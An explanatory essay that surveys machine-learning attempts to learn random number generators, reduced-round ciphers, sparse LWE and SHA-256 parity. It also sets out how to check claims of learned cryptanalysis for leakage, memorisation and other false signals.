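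Models can learn from as little as one bit per step. Tao and Barkeshli gave the model only the highest bit of each number from a plain linear congruential generator modulo 2¹⁶, and by the 256th position it predicted the next number's highest bit with 95% accuracy. So getting only one bit per example doesn't by itself explain why models fail on SHA-256 parity.

The largest PCG in these experiments had a 22-bit hidden number. Training used about 5.4 billion outputs and a model with 52 million parameters. To reach 90% accuracy, the model had to read about half the square root of the modulus in outputs, or 1,024 for 22 bits. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is a PCG with a 128-bit hidden number. If the trend continued that far, a model would need to read about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

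Training also became harder as the modulus grew. With a 20-bit modulus, a model trained from scratch was stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. Training succeeded only when it also used a smaller modulus, for example by starting from a model already trained on 18 bits.

Tao and Barkeshli describe their tasks as beyond published classical attacks because those attacks assume a known multiplier. That is a fair point about what the model has to work out for itself, but it doesn't apply to the size of the generator. They also report that, if the multiplier is known, a 2020 classical attack recovers the hidden number of the full 128-bit generator from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

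The Mersenne Twister is the default random number generator in many programs. It stores 624 words of 32 bits and computes new ones with XORs, shifts and fixed masks, so every output bit is the parity of some of the stored bits, and so is the parity of a whole output. Standard linear algebra can therefore use about 40,000 consecutive parity labels to predict all the later ones, even when the generator is unknown. The labels are the same kind as in the SHA-256 task, but the function that produces them is linear.

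Neural networks have matched the full-size Mersenne Twister, but with a lot of help from researchers. Hassan (2021), in *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, trained two small networks that got every bit right on a million new examples. Before training, Hassan picked out the three stored words that determine each new one, and then trained on stored words that an observer normally can't see. Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard (2026), in *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis*, built the same approach into a program. They acknowledge that the network only fits a known formula and is no faster than that formula.

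*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) reports 70–80% accuracy for a transformer that predicted Mersenne Twister outputs shortened to 8 or 12 bits. It is unclear what the model learned. Each new Mersenne Twister word depends on the words 227, 623 and 624 places back, but the paper's other experiments used 8-bit data in sequences of 256 numbers. If the prediction test used similar sequences, the model could not see two of those three words, and overlap between the training and test data would be a more likely explanation for its accuracy than a learned rule.

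### Ciphers with fewer rounds

Speck32/64 is a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. It uses the same kinds of operation as LEA and SHA-256. In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained networks to distinguish two kinds of Speck ciphertext pairs. In one kind, the two original messages differed by a chosen, fixed pattern, and in the other they were unrelated. Random guessing would be right half the time.

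The table compares Gohr's networks with a classical distinguisher that uses the exact probabilities of differences between ciphertexts.

| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Network (%) | Classical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 78.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 51.4 | 51.2 |

The networks did better at every number of rounds, so they used something besides the differences. But each added round removed a larger share of their remaining advantage over guessing. The sixth round removed about a third, the seventh removed 60% of what was left, and the eighth removed 88% of the remainder. Direct training on eight rounds failed, so Gohr trained that network in stages, starting from the one for seven. Its accuracy of 51.4% is still clearly above chance, by 28 standard errors on a million test pairs.

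A distinguisher can support an attack on a few more rounds than it covers. Gohr recovered keys for 11 and 12 rounds. In 2022, Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended this type of attack to 13 rounds, which is nine rounds short of the full cipher.

Networks have had similar results on other ciphers. Zhang and Wang's *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey and PRESENT* (2022) describes distinguishers for up to 7 of the 16 rounds of DES, 4 of Chaskey's 8 and 7 of PRESENT's 31. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) describes distinguishers for up to 12 of Simeck32/64's 32 rounds and a practical attack on 17. To reduce computation, *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) restricts the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1, so that simple logic can replace multiplication.

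These learners have an advantage over the learner in the parity task because someone chose a message difference known to leave traces after a few rounds. Random messages contain almost no pairs with that difference. The chance that two random strings differ by a given pattern is about one in four billion for 32-bit blocks and about one in 10³⁰ for 100-bit strings.

### Learning with errors when the secret is sparse

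Several hardness proofs for learning are based on learning with errors (LWE), but transformers can solve some LWE instances with sparse secrets, in which most of the secret's entries are 0. If the rest are all 1, each label is the sum of a few of the input numbers, modulo q, plus a small error. With q = 2, this would be the sparse parity problem with noise.

*SALSA* (2022) was the first such attack. It trains a transformer to predict the labels, then works out the secret from the model's predictions. It handled up to 128 unknowns, typically with three ones in the secret. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so a computer could try them all. The paper did not claim a better running time than existing attacks or any threat to real systems.

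Later versions first ran a classical lattice algorithm on the data to make most of the input numbers small. The resulting sums are easier to learn because they exceed the modulus less often. The remaining difficulty comes from "cruel bits", the 1s in the secret that still multiply large numbers. Until recently, transformers could handle at most three of them.

The newest work, *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), raised the limit to eight by using more data and showing the model each example several times. The table gives the largest number of ones in a secret that each method recovered. "Cool and Cruel" is an attack without machine learning that tries all possible values of the cruel bits.

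| Unknowns | Bits in the modulus | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier transformers | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | 28 | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | 41 | 75 | 63 | 60 |

Most of the computing time went into the classical step of preparing the data, which took about 42 million processor hours. Training one model took about five days on a single graphics processor.

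Without that step, difficulty rises quickly with the number of ones in the secret, as it does for sparse parities. With 64 unknowns, a million examples were always enough for Alfarano and colleagues to recover secrets with three ones. With six ones and noisy labels, they needed 50 million examples, each shown 20 times.

Real encryption keys are far denser. NIST's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys is based on a scheme called Kyber. In Kyber's smallest version, a typical key has 512 entries, of which about 352 are nonzero. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested several attacks on artificially sparse keys of this size. The transformer attack recovered a key with 9 nonzero entries, and the Cool and Cruel attack recovered one with 11. The probability that a normally generated key would be that sparse is less than 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰.

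Wenger and colleagues also ran a standard lattice attack for more than 1,100 hours without recovering a key, which made the newer methods look much stronger. Later work has disputed that comparison. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) showed that Cool and Cruel is a version of an attack known since 2017. According to Kirshanova's slides, the paper also found that a variant of the standard attack is about as fast as Cool and Cruel and needs fewer examples. So although the transformers are ahead of Cool and Cruel in the table, nobody has shown that they beat the best classical attacks.

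### Training examples that show the steps

Gradient training failed on the parity of 10 unknown positions among 100 when the examples contained only inputs and labels. Suppose each example also lists the running parity after each of the ten positions. For instance, if the input is 10110 and the positions are 1, 3 and 4, the list is 1, 0, 1, and its last entry is the label.

Every entry is now either a copy of one input bit or the XOR of two bits already written. At the last step, the learner has 109 bits to choose from, which form 5,886 pairs, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten input positions. The limit on the useful part of the gradient, relative to the size of the network's derivatives, rises from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.013.

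Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that including the intermediate results in the training data lets gradient descent on a recurrent network learn parities of many bits in polynomial time. The same holds for any task that breaks down into polynomially many steps, as long as each step depends on only a few earlier results. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki later proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update when it is given the correct earlier steps. Their experiments were consistent with this result.

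In 2023 Eran Malach showed that even a *linear* next-token predictor, which picks each new symbol using only weighted sums of the earlier ones, can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data include enough intermediate steps. Such a predictor can compute a NAND gate, whose output is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, by testing whether the sum of the two bits is below 1.5. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates, so if the intermediate steps include the result of every gate, the predictor needs only one such test at a time. Malach calls the number of intermediate symbols that a task needs its length complexity.

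Hiding the intermediate steps can make an easy rule infeasible to learn. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* considers programs that write one random bit after another, where the chance of a 1 depends on a weighted sum of earlier bits. If the learner sees all the bits, it can easily find the weights with ordinary logistic regression. But if it sees only the input and the final result, no efficient algorithm can learn all such programs, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard.

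The proof from pseudorandom functions fails when the training examples include intermediate steps. The distinguisher in the proof must produce training examples for a function that may be truly random, and a truly random function has no intermediate steps.

SHA-256 itself would be learnable from such data. Each of its roughly 125,000 gates combines two earlier bits, which leaves about 1.25 × 10¹¹ candidate rules per gate. If every wrong rule gives a different result from the right one on at least one input in eight, about 320 fully worked examples would be enough to identify the right rule for every gate with 99% confidence. The benchmark's 200 examples are not much fewer, but each contains only the input and the answer.

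### Carrying out an algorithm is different from inferring it

A model trained on worked examples of SHA-256 would learn to carry out a published algorithm, as a student could with pencil and paper, without finding any pattern in the hash.

Writing out the steps matters for using an algorithm as well as for learning one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of such limited depth can reach. It proves that when a model's written reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler words, the model's accuracy is at or below the ceiling, no matter how it was trained.

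One test of this requires combining a list of rearrangements of five objects in order. There are 60 possible answers, and a model that writes no intermediate steps is believed to do no better than guessing on long lists. Small transformers trained to write each intermediate result solved lists of 8 to 128 items perfectly, but erasing those results reduced their accuracy to the guessing rate. Models trained without steps did well only on lists short enough for their number of layers. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the written reasoning of openly available models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

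The theorem doesn't strictly apply to SHA-256 on 100-bit strings, because it concerns inputs of growing length. Still, a model would probably have to write out many of the hash's 64 successive rounds.

A model would also have to be extremely accurate. If it got each of the roughly 600 additions right 99.9% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would compute the whole hash correctly 55% of the time. After any error, its parity answer would be right only half the time, so its overall accuracy on parity would be about 77%. There seem to be no published tests from 2026 of how well language models compute SHA-256 without tools.

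In the benchmark, the difficulty comes earlier, because the labels don't tell a model which steps to write.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table lists what each learner could exploit and how far it got.

| Target | Weakness or help | Largest success | Full-strength version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generator | Low bits repeat quickly | Modulus of 2³² | Not cryptographic |
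| PCG | The same pattern, partly hidden | 22-bit hidden number | 128 bits in NumPy |
| Mersenne Twister | Linear, with hidden values supplied | Full size | Not cryptographic |
| Speck32/64 | Few rounds, chosen differences | Distinguisher for 8 rounds | 22 rounds |
| LWE at Kyber's smallest size | Sparse secret | 9 nonzero entries | About 352 |
| Parity of many bits | Visible intermediate values | Efficient in theory for any length | Labels only |

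In most of these cases, classical methods can exploit the same weakness at least as well. Gohr's small improvement over them on Speck is the clearest exception. SHA-256 parity gives a learner none of these advantages. Carries in the additions make the hash nonlinear, it uses all 64 rounds, and the only visible output is one final bit. Replacing the public starting value with a secret one, as the theoretical argument does, would add 256 unknown bits, about half of them ones.

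## How to judge a claim that a model has learned a hash or cipher

A predictor that reliably scores above 50% on new SHA-256 labels, without having the function built in, can tell those labels from coin tosses. It would be a distinguisher for the full hash, and nobody has published one. The same is true of a network that predicts the output of a full-strength cipher such as AES under a secret key. Either result would be a cryptanalytic discovery, so when someone reports one, a flaw in the experiment is usually the more likely explanation.

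Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. With the standard error of 0.5/√N given earlier, an advantage of ε is z standard errors above chance when

N = (z/(2ε))².

A guesser scores at least five standard errors above chance about once in 3.5 million tests. Meeting that standard requires at least 62,500 test strings for a measured accuracy of 51%, and at least 6.25 million for 50.1%. A predictor whose true accuracy is 51% will score below 51% about half the time, so with 62,500 strings it has only an even chance of passing. With 122,500, it passes about 98% of the time.

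A larger test doesn't fix other errors. For example, if some of the test strings were also in the training data, the false advantage is the same on a million strings as on a thousand.

### Claims about full ciphers

*Neuro-Cryptanalysis of DES and Triple-DES* (Alani, 2012) reports one of the boldest results, that trained networks turned ciphertexts back into plaintexts without finding the key. DES was the US encryption standard before AES, and Triple-DES applies it three times. The attack on DES took an average of 2,048 known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext and 51 minutes, and the attack on Triple-DES took 4,096 pairs and 72 minutes. Linear cryptanalysis, one of the classic attacks on DES, needs about 2⁴⁷ known pairs, about 70 billion times as many as Alani's attack on DES.

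Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, could not reproduce Alani's result with the same type of network. Their own best network predicted 99.7% of the ciphertext bits after one of DES's 16 rounds, where the baseline is 75% because one round moves half of the bits without scrambling them. After three rounds, the network was right 50% of the time. Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, also doubt that anyone could reproduce Alani's results, and point out that Alani provided no source code.

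Bellini and colleagues reviewed attempts to attack ciphers using only their inputs and outputs, and found that none had outperformed conventional attacks. They explain why some attempts succeeded by counting how many input bits affect each output bit. After one round of DES, each output bit depends on at most seven input bits, and a training set easily covers all 128 of their settings. After two rounds, half of the output bits depend on up to 43 input bits, which have almost nine trillion settings.

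They tested this explanation on two rounds of a miniature AES with 48-bit blocks, where each output bit depends on 12 input bits. A network trained on 2²⁴ (about 17 million) examples predicted one output bit with 99.6% accuracy. In two rounds of real AES, each output bit depends on 32 input bits, and they estimate that 95% accuracy would require 2⁶⁴ examples. From the third round on, each output bit depends on all 128 input bits.

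This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that full ciphers are unlearnable. Bellini and colleagues treat the output bits of a modern cipher as random functions of the input, which assumes that the cipher is strong. A function can also depend on every input bit and still be easy to learn. For example, Gaussian elimination quickly learns the parity of all the input bits.

Some claims about full ciphers hold up. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on about a million examples from Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys, and it predicted 98% of new output bits. But Hitag2 is weak, and other researchers had already broken it by conventional means. Bellini and colleagues found the experiment's description unclear, but think each output bit depended on only 15 of the input bits.

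*Deep Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (So, 2020) reported recovering keys from all the rounds of Speck32/64 and of Simon32/64, a similar small cipher. As the abstract states, the result held only for keys made of text, with 64 possible characters. This restriction reduces the number of possible keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴⁸. It also means that eight of the 64 key bits are known before training starts, because every ASCII character code starts with a 0 when written in eight bits.

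Kim, Lim and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep-Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers Revisited* that the networks got an average of 50% of the key bits right when the keys were random. They attribute the success on text keys to the unequal frequencies of 0 and 1 in the key bits and to the smaller number of possible keys. However, So's measure subtracted how often each bit takes a given value, and the text keys still counted as a success. One could test whether the cipher contributed anything by retraining the network with random strings in place of the ciphertexts. If it recovered just as many key bits, all of its information came from the way people write text. In their own experiments with random keys, Kim and colleagues recovered up to 12 key bits for a simplified AES and 6 for a simplified Speck, and concluded that recovering full keys from full ciphers this way is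 practically infeasible.

### An implausible result on AES

Gjorgjievska Perusheska, Mihajloska Trpceska and Dimitrova report the most extreme results in *Deep Learning-based Cryptanalysis of Different AES Modes of Operation*. They cut film reviews into blocks of 16 characters, encrypted about three million blocks with full AES, and trained a small network on 80% of them. In most settings, the network restored about 98% of the plaintext bits in the remaining blocks. In the best case, it restored 32% of those blocks without error.

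English text is partly predictable, which accounts for some of this. For the 16-character block "this film is bad", a program that ignores the ciphertext and outputs 01100000 for every character gets 100 of the 128 bits right, or 78%. The baseline for text is therefore far above 50%, but also far below 98%.

In counter mode, AES generates a string of bits called a keystream, which the sender combines with the message by XOR. The keystream depends on the key and on a starting value, which should be new for each message. Reusing the starting value repeats the keystream, a well-known mistake that can expose messages however strong the cipher is. Reuse should therefore have been the easiest setting for the network, but it averaged 93% there, compared with 98% when each message had its own starting value.

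With fresh starting values, the network apparently received only one 128-bit block of ciphertext at a time. Even someone with the key couldn't decrypt such a block without the starting value, so the 98% must come from an error somewhere, not a weakness in AES. The plaintext itself may have reached the network's input, since Gjorgjievska Perusheska and colleagues describe the inputs as pairs of plaintext and ciphertext blocks. Pairing each plaintext with an unrelated ciphertext and retraining would test this. If the accuracy stayed at 98%, the ciphertexts had contributed nothing.

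Claims about restoring plaintext are also hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted successes. Bellini and colleagues distinguish three measures: the share of outputs that are entirely right, the share with at least a chosen number of correct bits, and the share of all bits that are right. Random guessing on an 8-bit output gets the whole output right 0.4% of the time, at least half of its bits right 64% of the time, and 50% of all bits right on average. Hu and Zhao (2018), in *Research on Plaintext Restoration of AES Based on Neural Network*, reported restoring whole bytes of AES plaintext with a probability above 40%. This is about a hundred times the guessing rate for random bytes, but in English text, always guessing a space is right for about one character in six.

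### Common sources of false signals

In *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers*, Dani, Nakka and Saxena (2025) deliberately created a false signal. They encrypted two fixed messages with Speck32/64 many times under one key, and trained networks to tell which message a ciphertext came from. Each encryption used a random starting value with only 16 bits of randomness, so each message had only 65,536 possible ciphertexts. When the training data contained most of these ciphertexts many times, accuracy reached almost 99%.

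A network trained on only 10,000 ciphertexts classified 53.6% of 70,023 distinct test ciphertexts correctly, which is 19 standard errors above chance. However, 5,307 of the test ciphertexts were also in the training data. A network that memorized those and guessed on the rest would score 53.8%. The actual network scored 49.9% on the test ciphertexts that were not in its training data.

The table gives an example of each common source of false signals, and a check that would expose it.

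| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs seen in training | If 10% of the test strings are repeats, memorizing them gives 55% | Remove the repeats and score again |
| Few possible inputs | 2,000 random examples cover about 86% of all 10-bit strings, so memorizing gives 93% | Use inputs too long to repeat by chance, such as 100 random bits |
| Unequal labels | At least one of the first two hash bits is 1 for 75% of inputs | Compare with always giving the commonest label |
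| Non-random plaintext | A fixed answer gets 78% of the bits in "this film is bad" | Use random plaintexts, or swap in unrelated ciphertexts |
| Reused key | If every example has the same key, a network asked for the key can repeat one answer and score 100% | Test on keys that were not used in training |
| Best of many runs | The best of 100 guessers on 1,000 strings scores about 54% | Test the winner once on new strings |
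| Reduced rounds reported as full | A network can easily recognize SHA-256 after three rounds | Hash "abc" with the same code and compare the result with the published value |
| Access to a tool | One call to a SHA-256 library gives 100% | Remove the tool and inspect the logs, or add a secret key to the function |

The number of rounds is easy to report correctly. Goncharov put "few rounds" in the title of the SHA-256 experiments described earlier. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a blog post about the attack that Anthropic published in July, says of the seven-round version that "this is not the real cipher". It also calculates that just transmitting the data the attack needs, at a terabyte per second, would take about 20 trillion years.

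Peer review doesn't reliably catch such problems. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues surveyed 178 publications and examined about 50 in detail for *SoK*, their 2024 review of research that followed Gohr's work on Speck. They found severe methodological problems in some of the peer-reviewed papers, challenged those results, and wrote guidelines for future reviewers.

Shuffling the labels, the control that exposed a false signal in Sheppard's experiments, misses one important problem. If a string appears in both the training and test data, shuffling usually gives the two copies unrelated labels, so memorizing the first no longer helps with the second. The shuffled test then scores at chance even though the original score came from memorization. A better control tosses a coin once for each *different* string and gives every copy of that string the same label. These labels come from a truly random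 function, so any score above chance must come from memorization or some other flaw in the test. (If the real labels are unequal, the coin should be biased to match.)

### What a score near 50% shows

A score of 50.0% on 10,000 test strings makes a true accuracy above 51% unlikely, but only for the predictor tested. The same method might produce a better predictor with more training data.

Scores near chance also can't be used to rank models. If two models both guess on separate tests of 10,000 strings, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.7 percentage points. A leaderboard of such scores would change order with every new test set.

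Failure on SHA-256 parity also doesn't show that a model can't reason. On Singhal and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5-Thinking with code failed this task but solved most of the others perfectly. An ideal reasoner with no reason to try SHA-256 would probably also find no pattern and have to guess. It would be right to conclude that the labels look random, but that conclusion earns no credit on the benchmark.

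A score of 50% doesn't show that a hash or cipher is secure, since most methods in the benchmark failed on ordinary parity too. Learners would probably also score 50% on the hash parity task if it used MD5, for which anyone can now produce collisions.

The main experiment by Dani and colleagues is an example of a test that no cipher could fail. The encryption XORed the message with a starting value before applying the cipher. This starting value had the full 32 bits of randomness, and the network never saw it. XORing any fixed message with a uniformly random string gives a uniformly random string, so the ciphertexts of both messages had exactly the same distribution. This would be true of Speck with 22 rounds, one round or none. Every possible method had to score 50%, but Dani and colleagues took the result as evidence that the ciphers are secure, even with fewer rounds.

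A near-chance score therefore needs a positive control like Sheppard's, a similar task where the method should succeed. For SHA-256 parity, suitable controls include the parity of a few input bits and a version of the hash with very few rounds. Each control should use the same inputs, label format and number of examples as the SHA-256 task.

### Hash labels as a negative control

SHA-256 parity is more useful as a negative control for an experiment than as a test of a model, because any method that learns only from the training examples should score about 50%. A score well above that suggests that test labels have leaked, that the scoring is wrong, or that the model has recognized or run a program it had already learned.

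Two more sets of labels can help separate these explanations. One comes from the random function described above, which stores a coin toss for each string. The other is the parity of HMAC-SHA-256 with a secret key, which no tool can compute without the key. The inputs and procedure should be the same for all three sets of labels.

| SHA-256 parity | Parity with a secret key | Random function | Likeliest explanation |
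|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Leaked labels, repeated inputs or a scoring error |
| Above chance | Chance | Chance | The model recognized or ran SHA-256 |
| Above chance | Above chance | Chance | A leaked key, or a real pattern in SHA-256 |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | No advantage large enough to detect |

The result in the second row could in principle also come from a pattern that exists only for SHA-256's published starting value. Reading the model's logs or final program should show which explanation is right, because a program that calls the hash function is easy to recognize. The result in the third row would justify a much larger test, run by someone else, on new strings with a new key.

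A normal score on the control doesn't guarantee that the other results are sound. MLAgentBench's score on the SHA-256 parity control was normal, so the control would not have revealed whatever error pushed its scores on five other tasks far below chance.

The unkeyed version of the control will also become less reliable, because the benchmark is now public and future models may be trained on descriptions of it. A model given 100-bit strings with apparently random labels might then try SHA-256 parity early, check it against the examples and score 100%. Labels made with a fresh secret key avoid this problem, because knowing about the benchmark doesn't reveal the key.
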